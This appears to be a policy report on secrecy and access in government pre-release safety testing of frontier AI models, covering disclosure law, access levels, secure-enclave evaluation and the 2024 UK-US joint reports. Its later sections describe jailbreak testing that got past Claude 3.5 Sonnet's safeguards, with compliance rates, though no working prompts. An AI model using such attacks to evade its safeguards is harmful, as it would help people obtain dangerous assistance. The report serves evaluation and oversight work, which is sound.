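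| Part of the report | US, before release | US, a year after | UK, before release | UK, a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact of the test | Exemption 4, by refusing to confirm or deny | No good ground | Section 41 or 43, by refusing to confirm or deny | No good ground |
| Training methods and other developer secrets | Exemption 4; Trade Secrets Act forbids release | Same, except for what the developer has published | Section 41 (absolute) or 43 (qualified) | Same, except for what the developer has published |
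| The institute's scores | Exemption 4, open to dispute; Exemption 5 for a draft | Exemption 4, open to dispute | Section 22, 22A or 43 (all qualified) | Section 43 (qualified), with a weaker case |
| The institute's test questions | Exemption 1 if classified; otherwise doubtful | Same | Section 24 or 36 (both qualified) | Same, until the institute retires the test |
| A working attack on the safeguards | Exemption 1 if classified; Exemption 4, open to dispute | Same, with a weaker case if the developer has fixed the flaw | Section 24 or 31 (both qualified) | Same, with a weaker case if the developer has fixed the flaw |
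| Intelligence about hostile groups | Exemption 1 | Exemption 1, until declassified | Section 23 (absolute) or 24 (qualified) | Same |
| Staff advice | Exemption 5 | Exemption 5 | Section 36 (qualified) | Section 36 (qualified), with a weaker case |

Section 31, in the row on attacks, protects the prevention of crime.

Waiting a year helps a British request more than an American one. Before launch, UK AISI could argue that a low score would damage the developer's commercial plans and that nobody outside the company was yet using the model. A year later those plans are old, and thousands of organisations may depend on the product. Section 43 could therefore justify withholding the score before launch but not a year later. Exemption 4 has no comparable public-interest test, so a qualifying score can stay exempt for as long as the developer keeps it private.

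American law gives unclassified test questions little protection from disclosure. Agencies once used Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers internal personnel rules, to withhold material that would help people evade the law. The Supreme Court stopped this in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps and data on stored explosives. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government, so it doesn't clearly protect questions that CAISI wrote itself. CAISI might classify the most dangerous questions, buy some from a contractor who keeps them confidential, or argue for a narrow privilege that courts have recognised for the government's own commercial information. None of these is a secure basis for withholding a whole set of biology questions.

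Neither journalist can count on an answer before launch, since the basic time limit is 20 working days, or about a month. Britain has the same limit but allows extra time for weighing the public interest, and departments sometimes miss the deadline. In February 2026 the Commissioner found that DSIT had failed to answer a request within 20 working days and gave it another 30 calendar days to respond, according to the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

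### Requests so far

There appears to be no public record of anyone asking either institute for a full model report. One British request concerned a conference UK AISI was organising in San Francisco. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) released part of the information on invitees and spending within a week (*FOI2024-00412*, 2024). This is weak evidence of how DSIT would treat a model's test results, which involve a company's secrets.

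The closest American case is Protect Democracy's request for the White House's voluntary review framework, which went to two White House offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, but not to CAISI. El-Mallawany (2026) swore in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* that the Office of the National Cyber Director had said it would need more than 20 days. The White House science office had refused to accept a request sent as an attachment, and the other two bodies hadn't acknowledged theirs by 1 September 2026. The group sued that day (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

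On 30 October the government refused to release anything, "despite an agreement struck in September" with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its index. Officials had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and claimed that they could separate no part for release. They withheld the seven-page framework itself under Exemptions 1, 5 and 3. Exemption 3 covers secrets protected by another statute, in this case a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information.

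The claim under Exemption 1 is puzzling because The Next Web reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The seven pages may contain some of the classified thresholds, or officials may have classified the document later, which the rules allow under stricter conditions even after someone has requested it. Either explanation could justify withholding passages, but it is harder to see why every line should be secret in October.

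The use of Exemption 5 is also open to two objections. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and a finished policy isn't normally deliberative. The second objection may fail because the government also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents.

Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, name the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. Officials cited Exemption 4, among other grounds, arguing that they had derived the names from confidential customer lists submitted by companies. If a court accepted this reasoning, an institute could more easily withhold test scores too, by arguing that it had derived them from a confidential model. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any of these claims in the documents it reviewed by early November.

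### What the European AI Office keeps confidential

European Union law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to provide technical documents on a model's design, training and testing if the AI Office requests them. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also notify the Commission about the model and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards.

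Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the law to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It should therefore bind outside experts whom the American Trade Secrets Act would mostly not cover. The article protects trade secrets, including source code, as well as inspections, legal proceedings, national security and classified information. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality.

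The public receives much less information than the AI Office does. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of business secrets. The technical documents and incident reports are not published by default. Signatories of the code publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive material.

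The public can still request EU documents under a separate 2001 regulation, despite Article 78. The Commission may refuse a request to protect commercial interests or investigations, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. It may refuse a request to protect public security even when there is such an interest. A journalist could therefore ask the AI Office for a developer's model report and argue that people using the model need to know its risks, but would have to show why that need outweighs the developer's commercial interests.

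## Running the test while both sides keep their secrets

Secrecy law governs which records officials can withhold once they have them. During the test, secrecy depends on whose computers run the model, who can read what the testers type, and who still has a working password.

### Choosing a version and opening access

The developer and the institute first have to agree on which version of the model to test. The developer has reason to keep its candidate versions, planned launch date and possible late changes secret, because a rival could use them to time its own release. But if the developer also keeps them from the institute, the testers may spend their few weeks on a version that customers never see, and their scores may come from a weaker system than the one on sale. The testers need to know whether the developer made a late change, but not why. The developer could give the tested version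 a fixed identifier and repeat it at launch only if the model is the same, which would let the testers detect a change without learning anything about the training.

The developer then opens access, usually by keeping the model on its own servers and giving named testers network accounts. The institute now holds passwords to an unreleased product, and anyone who steals a password can use the model too. Overly tight limits on the accounts can also make the results misleading. If a model completes a hacking task in 2% of attempts, testers with a quota of ten attempts will see no success about 82% of the time. They might report that the model can't do the task, even though an attacker with a few hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed.

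### Levels of access and their risks

More access generally makes a test more informative, but it also lets a thief steal more or a careless tester leak more. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out this trade-off in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They drew on three workshops and consultations, involving 39 experts in all. The study, which Google supported, covers private testers and independent researchers but not government regulators, so it is a guide to the risks the institutes face but does not describe their tests.

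The study uses three levels of access:

- **Black-box access** lets testers send prompts and read the answers, with only basic documents about the model.
- **Grey-box access** adds a partial view of the inside. Testers might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or the raw "chain of thought", the text a model produces while working towards an answer. They might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of their own.
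- **White-box access** opens everything, including the training data and the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. They call the ratings indicative and expect them to change with context. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. The table shows only the high ratings.

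| What testers can reach | Access level | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Black or grey | Getting past the safeguards |
| The model's internals, to read | Grey or white | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| The model's internals, to change | Grey or white | Tampering; getting past the safeguards; use of the model to cause harm; access that outlasts the test |
| System settings | Black or grey | None |
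| Training data | Grey or white | Reconstruction of the developer's methods; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Black or grey | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and software | Black or grey | Access that outlasts the test |
| The computers that run the model | Grey or white | Stolen passwords; access that outlasts the test |

The paper concludes that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk. This includes fine-tuning, which UK AISI lists among the things a good test needs. The risk depends heavily on how the developer provides this access. If testers submit training examples and the developer does the fine-tuning on its own computers, the weights stay there. But the developer can then read the examples, which may reveal what the institute is looking for.

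The matrix has no column for the risk that the developer learns the institute's questions, and some of the study's recommended protections would increase that risk. Hurel and colleagues recommend recording and reviewing test sessions, and having the developer look for suspicious patterns of queries, to catch a tester trying to copy a model. UK AISI, however, wants a guarantee that developers will not log its tests. The two sides could compromise by recording the number and timing of queries but not their text, or by encrypting the text and opening it only after a suspected breach. Neither institute appears to have published such an arrangement.

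The other protections, such as physical security keys for logging in, passwords that expire automatically, and a checklist for closing accounts when a test ends, are easier to accept. They matter at every level because a stolen password or a forgotten account makes most of the other risks worse.

### Handling models with reduced safeguards

Some safeguards are trained into the model, which learns to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs, called classifiers, that check messages and block dangerous ones. The model may still refuse requests when the classifiers are off, so UK AISI asks for a "helpful only" version as well as the ability to switch safeguards on and off. By comparing the combinations, testers can work out which safeguard stopped an attack and what would happen if it failed.

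The developer normally keeps the reduced-safeguard version on its own computers and gives the testers access. A leak of this version is more serious than the leak of a launch date, because an outsider could use it in a real attack. But if the developer withholds it, testers have to break the safeguards before they can measure the model's abilities. If they fail, they can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards blocked it. Their score is therefore a minimum, and a more patient attacker may do better.

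Testers also benefit from knowing how the safeguards work. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied "non-public tooling and safeguard details". CyberScoop reported broader access, to the companies' models, classifiers and training data. If CyberScoop is right, the institutes received one of the kinds of material that the RUSI paper describes as most useful for reconstructing a developer's methods.

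A tester who knows what a classifier looks for can search for gaps instead of guessing. That compensates for having only a handful of specialists and a few weeks, when many thousands of people will try the model after launch. But if the same details leaked, attackers could use them to defeat the safeguards. The testers should also disclose in their report that they had inside knowledge, even if they can't disclose what they knew, because an attack that took them two days might take an outsider two months.

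Research partnerships can give testers more access than a single test requires. Google DeepMind (2025) promised UK AISI access to "our proprietary models, data and ideas", and the two are studying how to monitor a model's chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought helps testers see how a model reached an answer. But a rival could train an imitation on a large collection of this text, so the developer has good reason to restrict who stores it and for how long.

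The institute's own systems need protection too, since they hold the transcripts and may run dangerous tasks. After mishaps in its tests, UK AISI announced security changes to its evaluations on 1 October 2026 and acknowledged that work remained.

### Running the tests and reporting back

When the model's answers come back, the institute should be able to grade them without sharing its marking guides. UK AISI has specialists write these guides for open-ended questions, and a language model uses them to grade the answers. A guide is more sensitive than its question because it describes a correct answer. If the grading model runs on another company's servers, that company could read the guide, so the institute has good reason to grade the answers on computers it controls.

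UK AISI also separates practice tasks from test tasks. Staff use the practice tasks to find the prompts and software tools that get the best performance from a new model, then measure the model on the test tasks, which they haven't used for tuning. The institute adopted this method to avoid inflated scores, but it also keeps the test tasks off the developer's servers until the end.

With so little time, testers can use the developer's internal results to avoid a bad mistake. If the company found that a model solved 60% of a certain type of problem and the institute finds 15%, the institute's software may well be faulty. Without the company's figure, the testers could wrongly report that the model is weak. But they may also stop investigating once their figure matches the company's, so there is reason to write down the method and the expected form of the results beforehand, as UK AISI says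 it does.

When the institute reports a weak safeguard before launch, the developer probably needs an example of a working attack as well as a score. Once shared, that attack no longer reliably tests the repair, because the developer can block its exact wording without stopping the underlying method. The institute can withhold several similar attacks and try them on the repaired version, but there may not be time for this if the launch is two days away.

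A RUSI paper recommends a contract term requiring testers to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. A private tester could easily agree to this, but a government institute might not be able to if explaining the danger would mean revealing classified information to engineers without clearance.

### Where the model and the questions meet

The developer won't normally hand over its weights, because anyone who copies them has the whole model and can run it without the developer's controls. The government is just as unwilling to hand over its most sensitive questions. But the model has to receive the questions to answer them, and on an ordinary computer, whoever controls the machine can generally read both the weights and the questions.

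With **remote access**, the institute sends its questions to the model on the developer's machine. This is cheap and quick, and it protects the weights well. To keep its questions secret, however, the institute relies on the developer's promise not to record them, which it can't easily check. It could include a few invented facts in the questions and test whether the developer's next model reproduces them, but this would detect a leak only after it had happened.

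**Testing in a classified facility** lets the government keep the intelligence behind its questions at a site it controls, where only people with clearance can enter. But the developer has to place a copy of the model inside or provide a connection that meets the government's security rules. Either way, the developer relies on officials to protect its product.

In the United States, CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so it needs other agencies for the classified testing that its 2026 agreements support. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce brings these agencies together. The American institute set it up in November 2024 with members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. A weapons specialist from an Energy Department laboratory, for example, can judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear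 device is correct without writing down the right answer for CAISI or the developer.

The public does not know which models have gone through classified testing, or whether any developer handed over weights for it. This kind of testing can hurt the developer even if nothing leaks, because its engineers may learn that the model gave a dangerous answer but not what made the answer dangerous. They might then block a whole subject, including harmless questions from students, because nobody can tell them which questions are safe to answer.

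**Secure hardware** offers a way to run a test without either side seeing the other's data. It relies on a secure enclave, a sealed area in a computer chip that even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read. A test could work as follows:

1. The developer and the institute inspect the testing program and agree on what it may output, such as a single overall score.
2. The chip starts the program inside the enclave and encrypts the memory it uses.
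3. The chip issues a signed statement showing exactly which program is running.
4. Each side checks the statement. The developer then sends its encrypted weights and the institute its encrypted questions, with keys that only the sealed program can use.
5. The program puts the questions to the model, scores the answers and releases the agreed output. The rest stays sealed until the program deletes it.

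Both sides can check this instead of relying on a promise, but they still have to trust the chip's maker. RUSI's matrix also lists "side-channel" attacks, in which someone works out secrets from indirect signs such as timing or power use. The signed statement covers the program but doesn't by itself prove that the developer loaded the same model it will release. A fixed identifier for the weights could help prove that.

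Strict secrecy can also make errors hard to find. If a model unexpectedly scores 12%, someone needs to read its answers to learn whether it lacked the knowledge or wrote them in a format the program couldn't mark. Releasing the full answers would allow this check but could reveal much of what the questions asked. How much stays confidential therefore depends on what output the two sides agree to release.

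### What OpenMined has demonstrated

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on private data, has worked on this problem with UK AISI since the institute was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot by staff from UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined. They used OpenMined's PySyft software to run a test in a secure enclave on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, and UK AISI hosted a set of biology questions called CAMEL-bio.

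The pilot showed that the hardware and software could work together on a real evaluation task. It provided less evidence about whether companies and governments would trust them, because the model was open-source and the questions came from a public dataset, so a leak would have harmed no one.

A later trial involved real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes work with Google and AVERI, a non-profit that studies the auditing of AI systems. "Double-blind" means that the developer could not see the questions and the testers could not see the model's protected contents. The questions came from unpublished sets belonging to MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The claim to be first is OpenMined's own. The trial is much better evidence that large organisations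 will accept the method.

A fixed list of questions is also easier to run in a sealed system than an interactive test. In a hacking test, the model may use several tools and attack a network of simulated computers over many hours, and specialists may change their approach as they watch. All of that would have to happen inside the sealed system or connect to it without leaking secrets.

CAISI's use of the technology is still a plan. NIST writes that its collaboration with OpenMined will use PySyft for evaluations that meet the security needs of both developers and data owners, and that the results will inform voluntary standards. There appears to be no public report of either UK AISI or CAISI using secure hardware to test a real frontier model before its release.

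### Sharing between London and Washington

When two governments test the same model, each can catch faults the other missed. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to share access and published two joint reports that year, both of which stated their limits. They continued to cooperate on the safeguard tests with Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute thanked the companies for access and praised its "successful collaboration with CAISI", which suggests that developers opened the models to the British testers directly. The institutes have not published which results they exchange or the rules for doing so.

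Britain had unusually good access by 2026. CEPA's *britain sets ai safety standards* reports that UK AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. But the United States was starting to claim first access. An executive order of June 2026 provided for the US government to preview "covered" frontier models, those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that this voluntary preview would come before access for any other "trusted partner".

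In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

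Politico's sources were that official and one other person with knowledge of the matter, according to *ΗΠΑ*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of the story. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the White House did not immediately reply to either. The British government said only that UK AISI continued to work closely with the United States and with both companies.

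The evidence that the request prevented a British test concerns one model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, had told a parliamentary committee earlier in September that the institute lacked access to it. Anthropic had said that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to include international partners. That fits the reported request well, but Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that the request was why the institute lacked access. De Zoete also wrote that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so Britain had not lost all access to unreleased models.

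On its face, the request concerned the order of testing and did not exclude Britain permanently, but a delay can amount to exclusion when the testing window is short. If a developer allows four weeks before launch and American agencies use three, UK AISI has time for little beyond its automated tests. Securing American systems could take longer than testing the model, and the published accounts mention no deadline. The companies could in principle have refused, but the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic only three months earlier.

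The White House soon changed its mind, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), carrying a Reuters summary, says American developers could again give Britain early access. Spokespeople for President Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, also citing the Telegraph, attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister.

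The next day, Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the September request had reportedly gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement doesn't establish that UK AISI has received Mythos 5.1. He was confident about access to the latest models but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

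## What the two joint reports of 2024 disclosed and withheld

In late 2024 the British and American institutes published detailed results for two models they had tested before release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (called Sonnet below) and OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. For each model, the institutes wrote a short summary and a long technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

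The reports are only partly joint. Each institute ran its own tests and then compared methods and interpretations with the other, so almost every result comes from one institute alone. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks, but noted that the institutes had never before shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model.

Outsiders had learned much less from an earlier test. In June 2024, Anthropic's announcement *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* said that UK AISI had tested the original version of the model before release and passed its results to US AISI. An Effective Altruism Forum post, also called *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, guessed that UK AISI's access was "maximally shallow", since Anthropic would otherwise have said so. The guess may have been wrong, but the announcement gave readers little other evidence.

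### What users knew at launch

Anthropic released Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report on 19 November, 28 days later. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published that report on 18 December, 13 days later. Neither report explains the delay. The institutes had given each developer their initial findings before launch, so they probably spent the remaining time on checking and writing, and perhaps on waiting for the developer's comments.

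For those 28 days, Sonnet's users could know that two governments had tested the model but not what they had found. On 7 November, Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024) reported that Anthropic had tested the model with both institutes to ensure that it met the standards for "ASL-2", a level on Anthropic's own risk scale. The institutes' report doesn't mention this rating, though a reader of the article could easily have concluded that the governments had confirmed it. The AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in a public database of AI agents, lists the rating as the developer's conclusion and, separately, the institutes' work as outside testing.

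For a company deciding on launch day whether to build a customer service agent on Sonnet, the most useful finding would have been that known attacks got past the model's safeguards. The company could have added its own filters or given the agent fewer powers. The finding was published on 19 November, when the agent might already have been running for weeks. However, the institutes also wrote that other public models had the same weakness, so a well-informed buyer would have assumed it from the start.

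OpenAI's users had more to read at launch, but all the figures came from the company. In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) devoted one sentence to the institutes' tests and stated that they were "not included in this report". The card did include OpenAI's own safety results. For example, o1 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time on a difficult set of harmful requests, compared with 71% for the earlier GPT-4o. The 13-day wait for the institutes' findings probably did users little harm, since the institutes found that o1 performed much like models already on sale, except on some cryptography problems.

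The delay was shorter still for some software developers. Epoch AI's *o1*, a page from a research group that tracks AI models, dates the release to 17 December. Stanford HELM, a university benchmarking project, used the same date to label the version in its safety tests. Anyone who started with that version could read the institutes' report a day later, although it's unclear how closely it matched the version the institutes had tested.

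### How the institutes ran the tests

In most of the tests, the model acted as an agent, meaning it could take actions on a computer as well as write text. The testing software sent the model a description of its task and tools, such as a command line and a file editor, and the model replied with a command. The software ran the command in an isolated virtual environment, added the result to the record and sent the full record back to the model. This continued until the model finished or ran out of turns.

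Staff tuned the software on practice tasks, then ran the full set. The early version of o1 they received often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, so they added simple ways for it to recover from errors and ran the tests again.

US AISI relied mainly on public test sets:

- **Cybench** contains 40 hacking challenges from four professional-level competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt.
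- **MLAgentBench** asks an agent to improve a machine-learning program, for example one that identifies sea creatures in photographs. The starting program scores 0% and the best human result 100%.
- **LAB-Bench** consists of multiple-choice questions on practical biology. US AISI used five of its eight sets, or 1,166 questions, on reading DNA and protein sequences, planning molecular cloning, correcting laboratory protocols, and interpreting figures and tables. Answers from PhD-level experts provide a comparison.

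UK AISI used more tests of its own. Of its 47 hacking tasks, 15 came from a public competition, and its staff and outside specialists had developed the other 32 privately. Reviewers rated the skill each task required, using levels such as "technical non-expert", who might be a software engineer new to security, and "apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. UK AISI also set tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, and adapted just over half of these groups of tasks from METR.

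The headline hacking score counts a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. This is reasonable, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't.

The institutes reported uncertainty as a standard error, which estimates how far a score might move if they had drawn a different sample of similar tasks. It doesn't cover changes to the agent software, which can move a score just as much. The table gives standard errors for the American scores. UK AISI showed its error bars mostly in charts, but a score of 36% on only 14 apprentice-level tasks would have a standard error of about 13 points.

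| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% ± 7 | 35% ± 8 | 45% ± 8 | 35% ± 8 |
| Hacking tasks, non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning programs (US) | 57% ± 7 | 46% ± 5 | 48% ± 4 | 49% ± 7 |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
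| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The institutes compared Sonnet with its predecessor from June 2024 and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, although not every test included all three. They compared o1 with the same models and the upgraded Sonnet. They warned against using these comparisons to choose a product, partly because they had tuned the agent software to particular models. In the first round they tuned it mainly to the two versions of Sonnet, so small leads over OpenAI's models could have come from the tuning.

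### Sonnet's abilities

In the American hacking tests, Sonnet solved 13 challenges and its best rival solved 14. Both solved only challenges from the easier part of the set. No model in either report solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

UK AISI also had specialists work with Sonnet on tasks it had failed alone, to see how much help it needed. In one difficult task, Sonnet consistently found two of the three weaknesses in the target system but could not exploit the crucial one, even with hints. In an easier task, it failed to write a working attack even when given the right strategy and part of the code. These results are more informative than the percentages because they show that a beginner relying on Sonnet would still have needed someone who could complete the attack.

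UK AISI checked whether Sonnet might have seen the public tasks during training. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks, which could mean it had memorised some public answers. But the two sets of tasks were small and covered different problems, so the difference could have other causes. The institute concluded that memorisation did not explain its overall findings.

On machine-learning programs, Sonnet averaged 57% and the older version 46%, but US AISI wrote that the difference was not statistically significant. (The report's list of main findings gives 48% for the older version, but the detailed table gives 46%.) For the o1 report, US AISI reran the test with ten attempts per task instead of five. Each attempt could run to 100 messages instead of 60, but its tools could run for only two hours in total, down from a possible ten. Sonnet's score fell to 49% and the older version's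 to 30%. Chance and the changes in method had moved the scores by about as much as the models differed from each other.

In biology, Sonnet did significantly worse than the human experts on three of the five question sets. It matched them on reading tables and slightly exceeded them on DNA and protein sequences, where it could run Python programs designed for biology. Without those programs, it did much worse than the experts on sequences. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the official summary, called this use of tools a pilot. Tool use matters for measuring risk because a model tested without tools can look much less capable than it will be for an ordinary user.

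### Getting past Sonnet's safeguards

The most worrying findings about Sonnet concerned its safeguards. Both institutes tested these with "jailbreaks", prompts that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They used mostly public techniques that they had not adapted to the new model.

UK AISI had used a public technique to develop one attack against the earlier Sonnet. Against the upgraded model, this attack drew compliant answers to about 78% of the harmful requests in a public test set on the first try, and 98% within five tries. The attack did not seem to make the model less capable, as the model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions barely changed. When Sonnet acted as an agent, another simple attack raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%.

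US AISI rated the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. When staff asked for harmful help directly, 98% of responses got the lowest score. With each of four attacks, at least half the responses scored 4 or 5. Given 20 tries, one attack worked on 53% of requests with the old version but only 19% with the new one.

UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting harmful answers. An institute anxious to please the developer would have had reason to soften such a clear statement about a commercial product. The conclusion is still narrower than a finding that Sonnet was dangerous, because most of UK AISI's scores recorded whether the model complied, without checking whether its answer was correct. The tests also covered only defences built into the system, and a company may have others, such as watching accounts for signs of misuse.

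### What the o1 report found

OpenAI's o1 outperformed the other models on one test, solving 18 of the 40 public hacking challenges against 14 for the best comparison models. It solved every challenge that any of them solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. The standard errors overlap, but all the models faced the same challenges, so comparing them task by task is more informative. Compared with either model that scored 14, o1 solved the same challenges and four more. If two models were equally good, four differences would all favour the same one by chance about one time in eight, so the lead is suggestive but not conclusive.

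The limit of 100 messages may have limited o1's performance, because o1 was still solving challenges late in its attempts, after the other models had mostly levelled off. The institutes also spent much less on each task than paying a person to do it would cost, and a determined attacker could spend more.

UK AISI found no such lead for o1 in hacking. o1 scored 79% on its non-expert tasks, compared with 90% for Sonnet. For apprentice-level tasks, the report's list of main findings puts o1 at 46%, level with the best comparison model, but its detailed results put o1 at 36%. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also gives 36%, so the 46% is probably a mistake.

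In software engineering, o1 scored 50%, compared with 67% for Sonnet. About two-fifths of that gap came from one group of tasks, in which the model must notice when a tool is faulty. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts at these tasks, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. The tested version of o1 had known problems using tools, so the low score may have been due to a temporary fault.

US AISI's biology tests found o1 weaker than human experts on four of the five question sets and about equal to them on the fifth, which covered tables. It matched the experts on cloning when testers asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer. US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that multiple choice had inflated the models' scores. Some of the new errors were very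 small. On one question, o1 answered 380 when the answer key had 379.

The o1 report has no section on safeguards and does not explain why. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had not finished the safeguards. The institutes wrote that their version lacked the "full set of mitigations" planned for the public release, so breaking its safeguards would have revealed little about the product. But the public had no government finding on how well o1 resisted misuse. OpenAI's system card reported that o1 withstood jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o, and neither institute published a test of that claim.

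These scores are now of historical interest. Epoch AI ranked o1 first of the 86 models it tracked when o1 was released, but by June 2026 ranked it 117th of 240 and the October 2024 version of Sonnet 149th. The reports are now more useful as a record of how much the two governments chose to publish.

### A checklist for both reports

The table covers the same nine questions for each report. "Withheld with a reason" means that the institutes said they were leaving something out and explained why.

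| Item | Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Partly disclosed: identifier of the public version, though the institutes tested a pre-release one | Partly disclosed: "a version of o1", with no identifier |
| Length and kind of access | Partly disclosed: a "limited period"; one use of a reduced-safeguard version | Partly disclosed: a "limited period"; some safeguards missing |
| Test questions | Partly disclosed: public sets named, some private tasks described | Partly disclosed: same |
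| Number of attempts | Disclosed for the main hacking and software tests | Disclosed for the main hacking and software tests |
| Biological results | Partly disclosed: US results only | Partly disclosed: US results only |
| Redactions | Partly disclosed: attack details and UK biology results left out | Partly disclosed: UK biology results left out |
| Developer's role in review | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
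| Changes made because of the findings | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Verdict on whether release was safe | Withheld with a reason | Withheld with a reason |

The Sonnet report gives the release date as 22 October in one place and 10 October in another. The second is probably an error, because the model's public identifier contains the 22 October date. More seriously, the institutes describe their subject as the released model but also warn that they tested a "pre-deployment version" and that an updated one might give different results. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic changed the model between testing and release. For o1, the institutes mention missing safeguards, so readers know that the tested and released versions differed, but not by how much.

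Neither report gives the date when access to the model began or the number of days it lasted. UK AISI did write that time constraints kept it from assessing the upper limit of o1's abilities. Readers would judge that remark differently if the institute had three days rather than three weeks.

An appendix to the Sonnet report reveals that US AISI had a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the public could not use. The institute used this version to grade the answers that jailbreaks produced, because an ordinary model might refuse. The report doesn't make clear whether either institute also used it to measure Sonnet's abilities. This omission matters less for competition puzzles, which a model has little reason to refuse, than it would for questions about weapons.

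Both reports omit the British results on biology. They state that UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time" but give no reason. The omission matters because US AISI's published tests covered only practical research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. UK AISI may have tested that more dangerous knowledge, which would be a good reason not to publish, but it did not say so. Either way, the reports contain no results on whether the models have knowledge of biological weapons, which is what most worries people about AI and biology.

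UK AISI explained that it uses private hacking tasks because they can represent particular kinds of misuse and models are less likely to have seen them in training. The Sonnet report refers to jailbreaks by number and includes no working prompt, so readers can see how well the attacks worked but cannot copy them. It doesn't say whether anything else was removed. NIST updated both online summaries in early 2025 without noting what it had changed.

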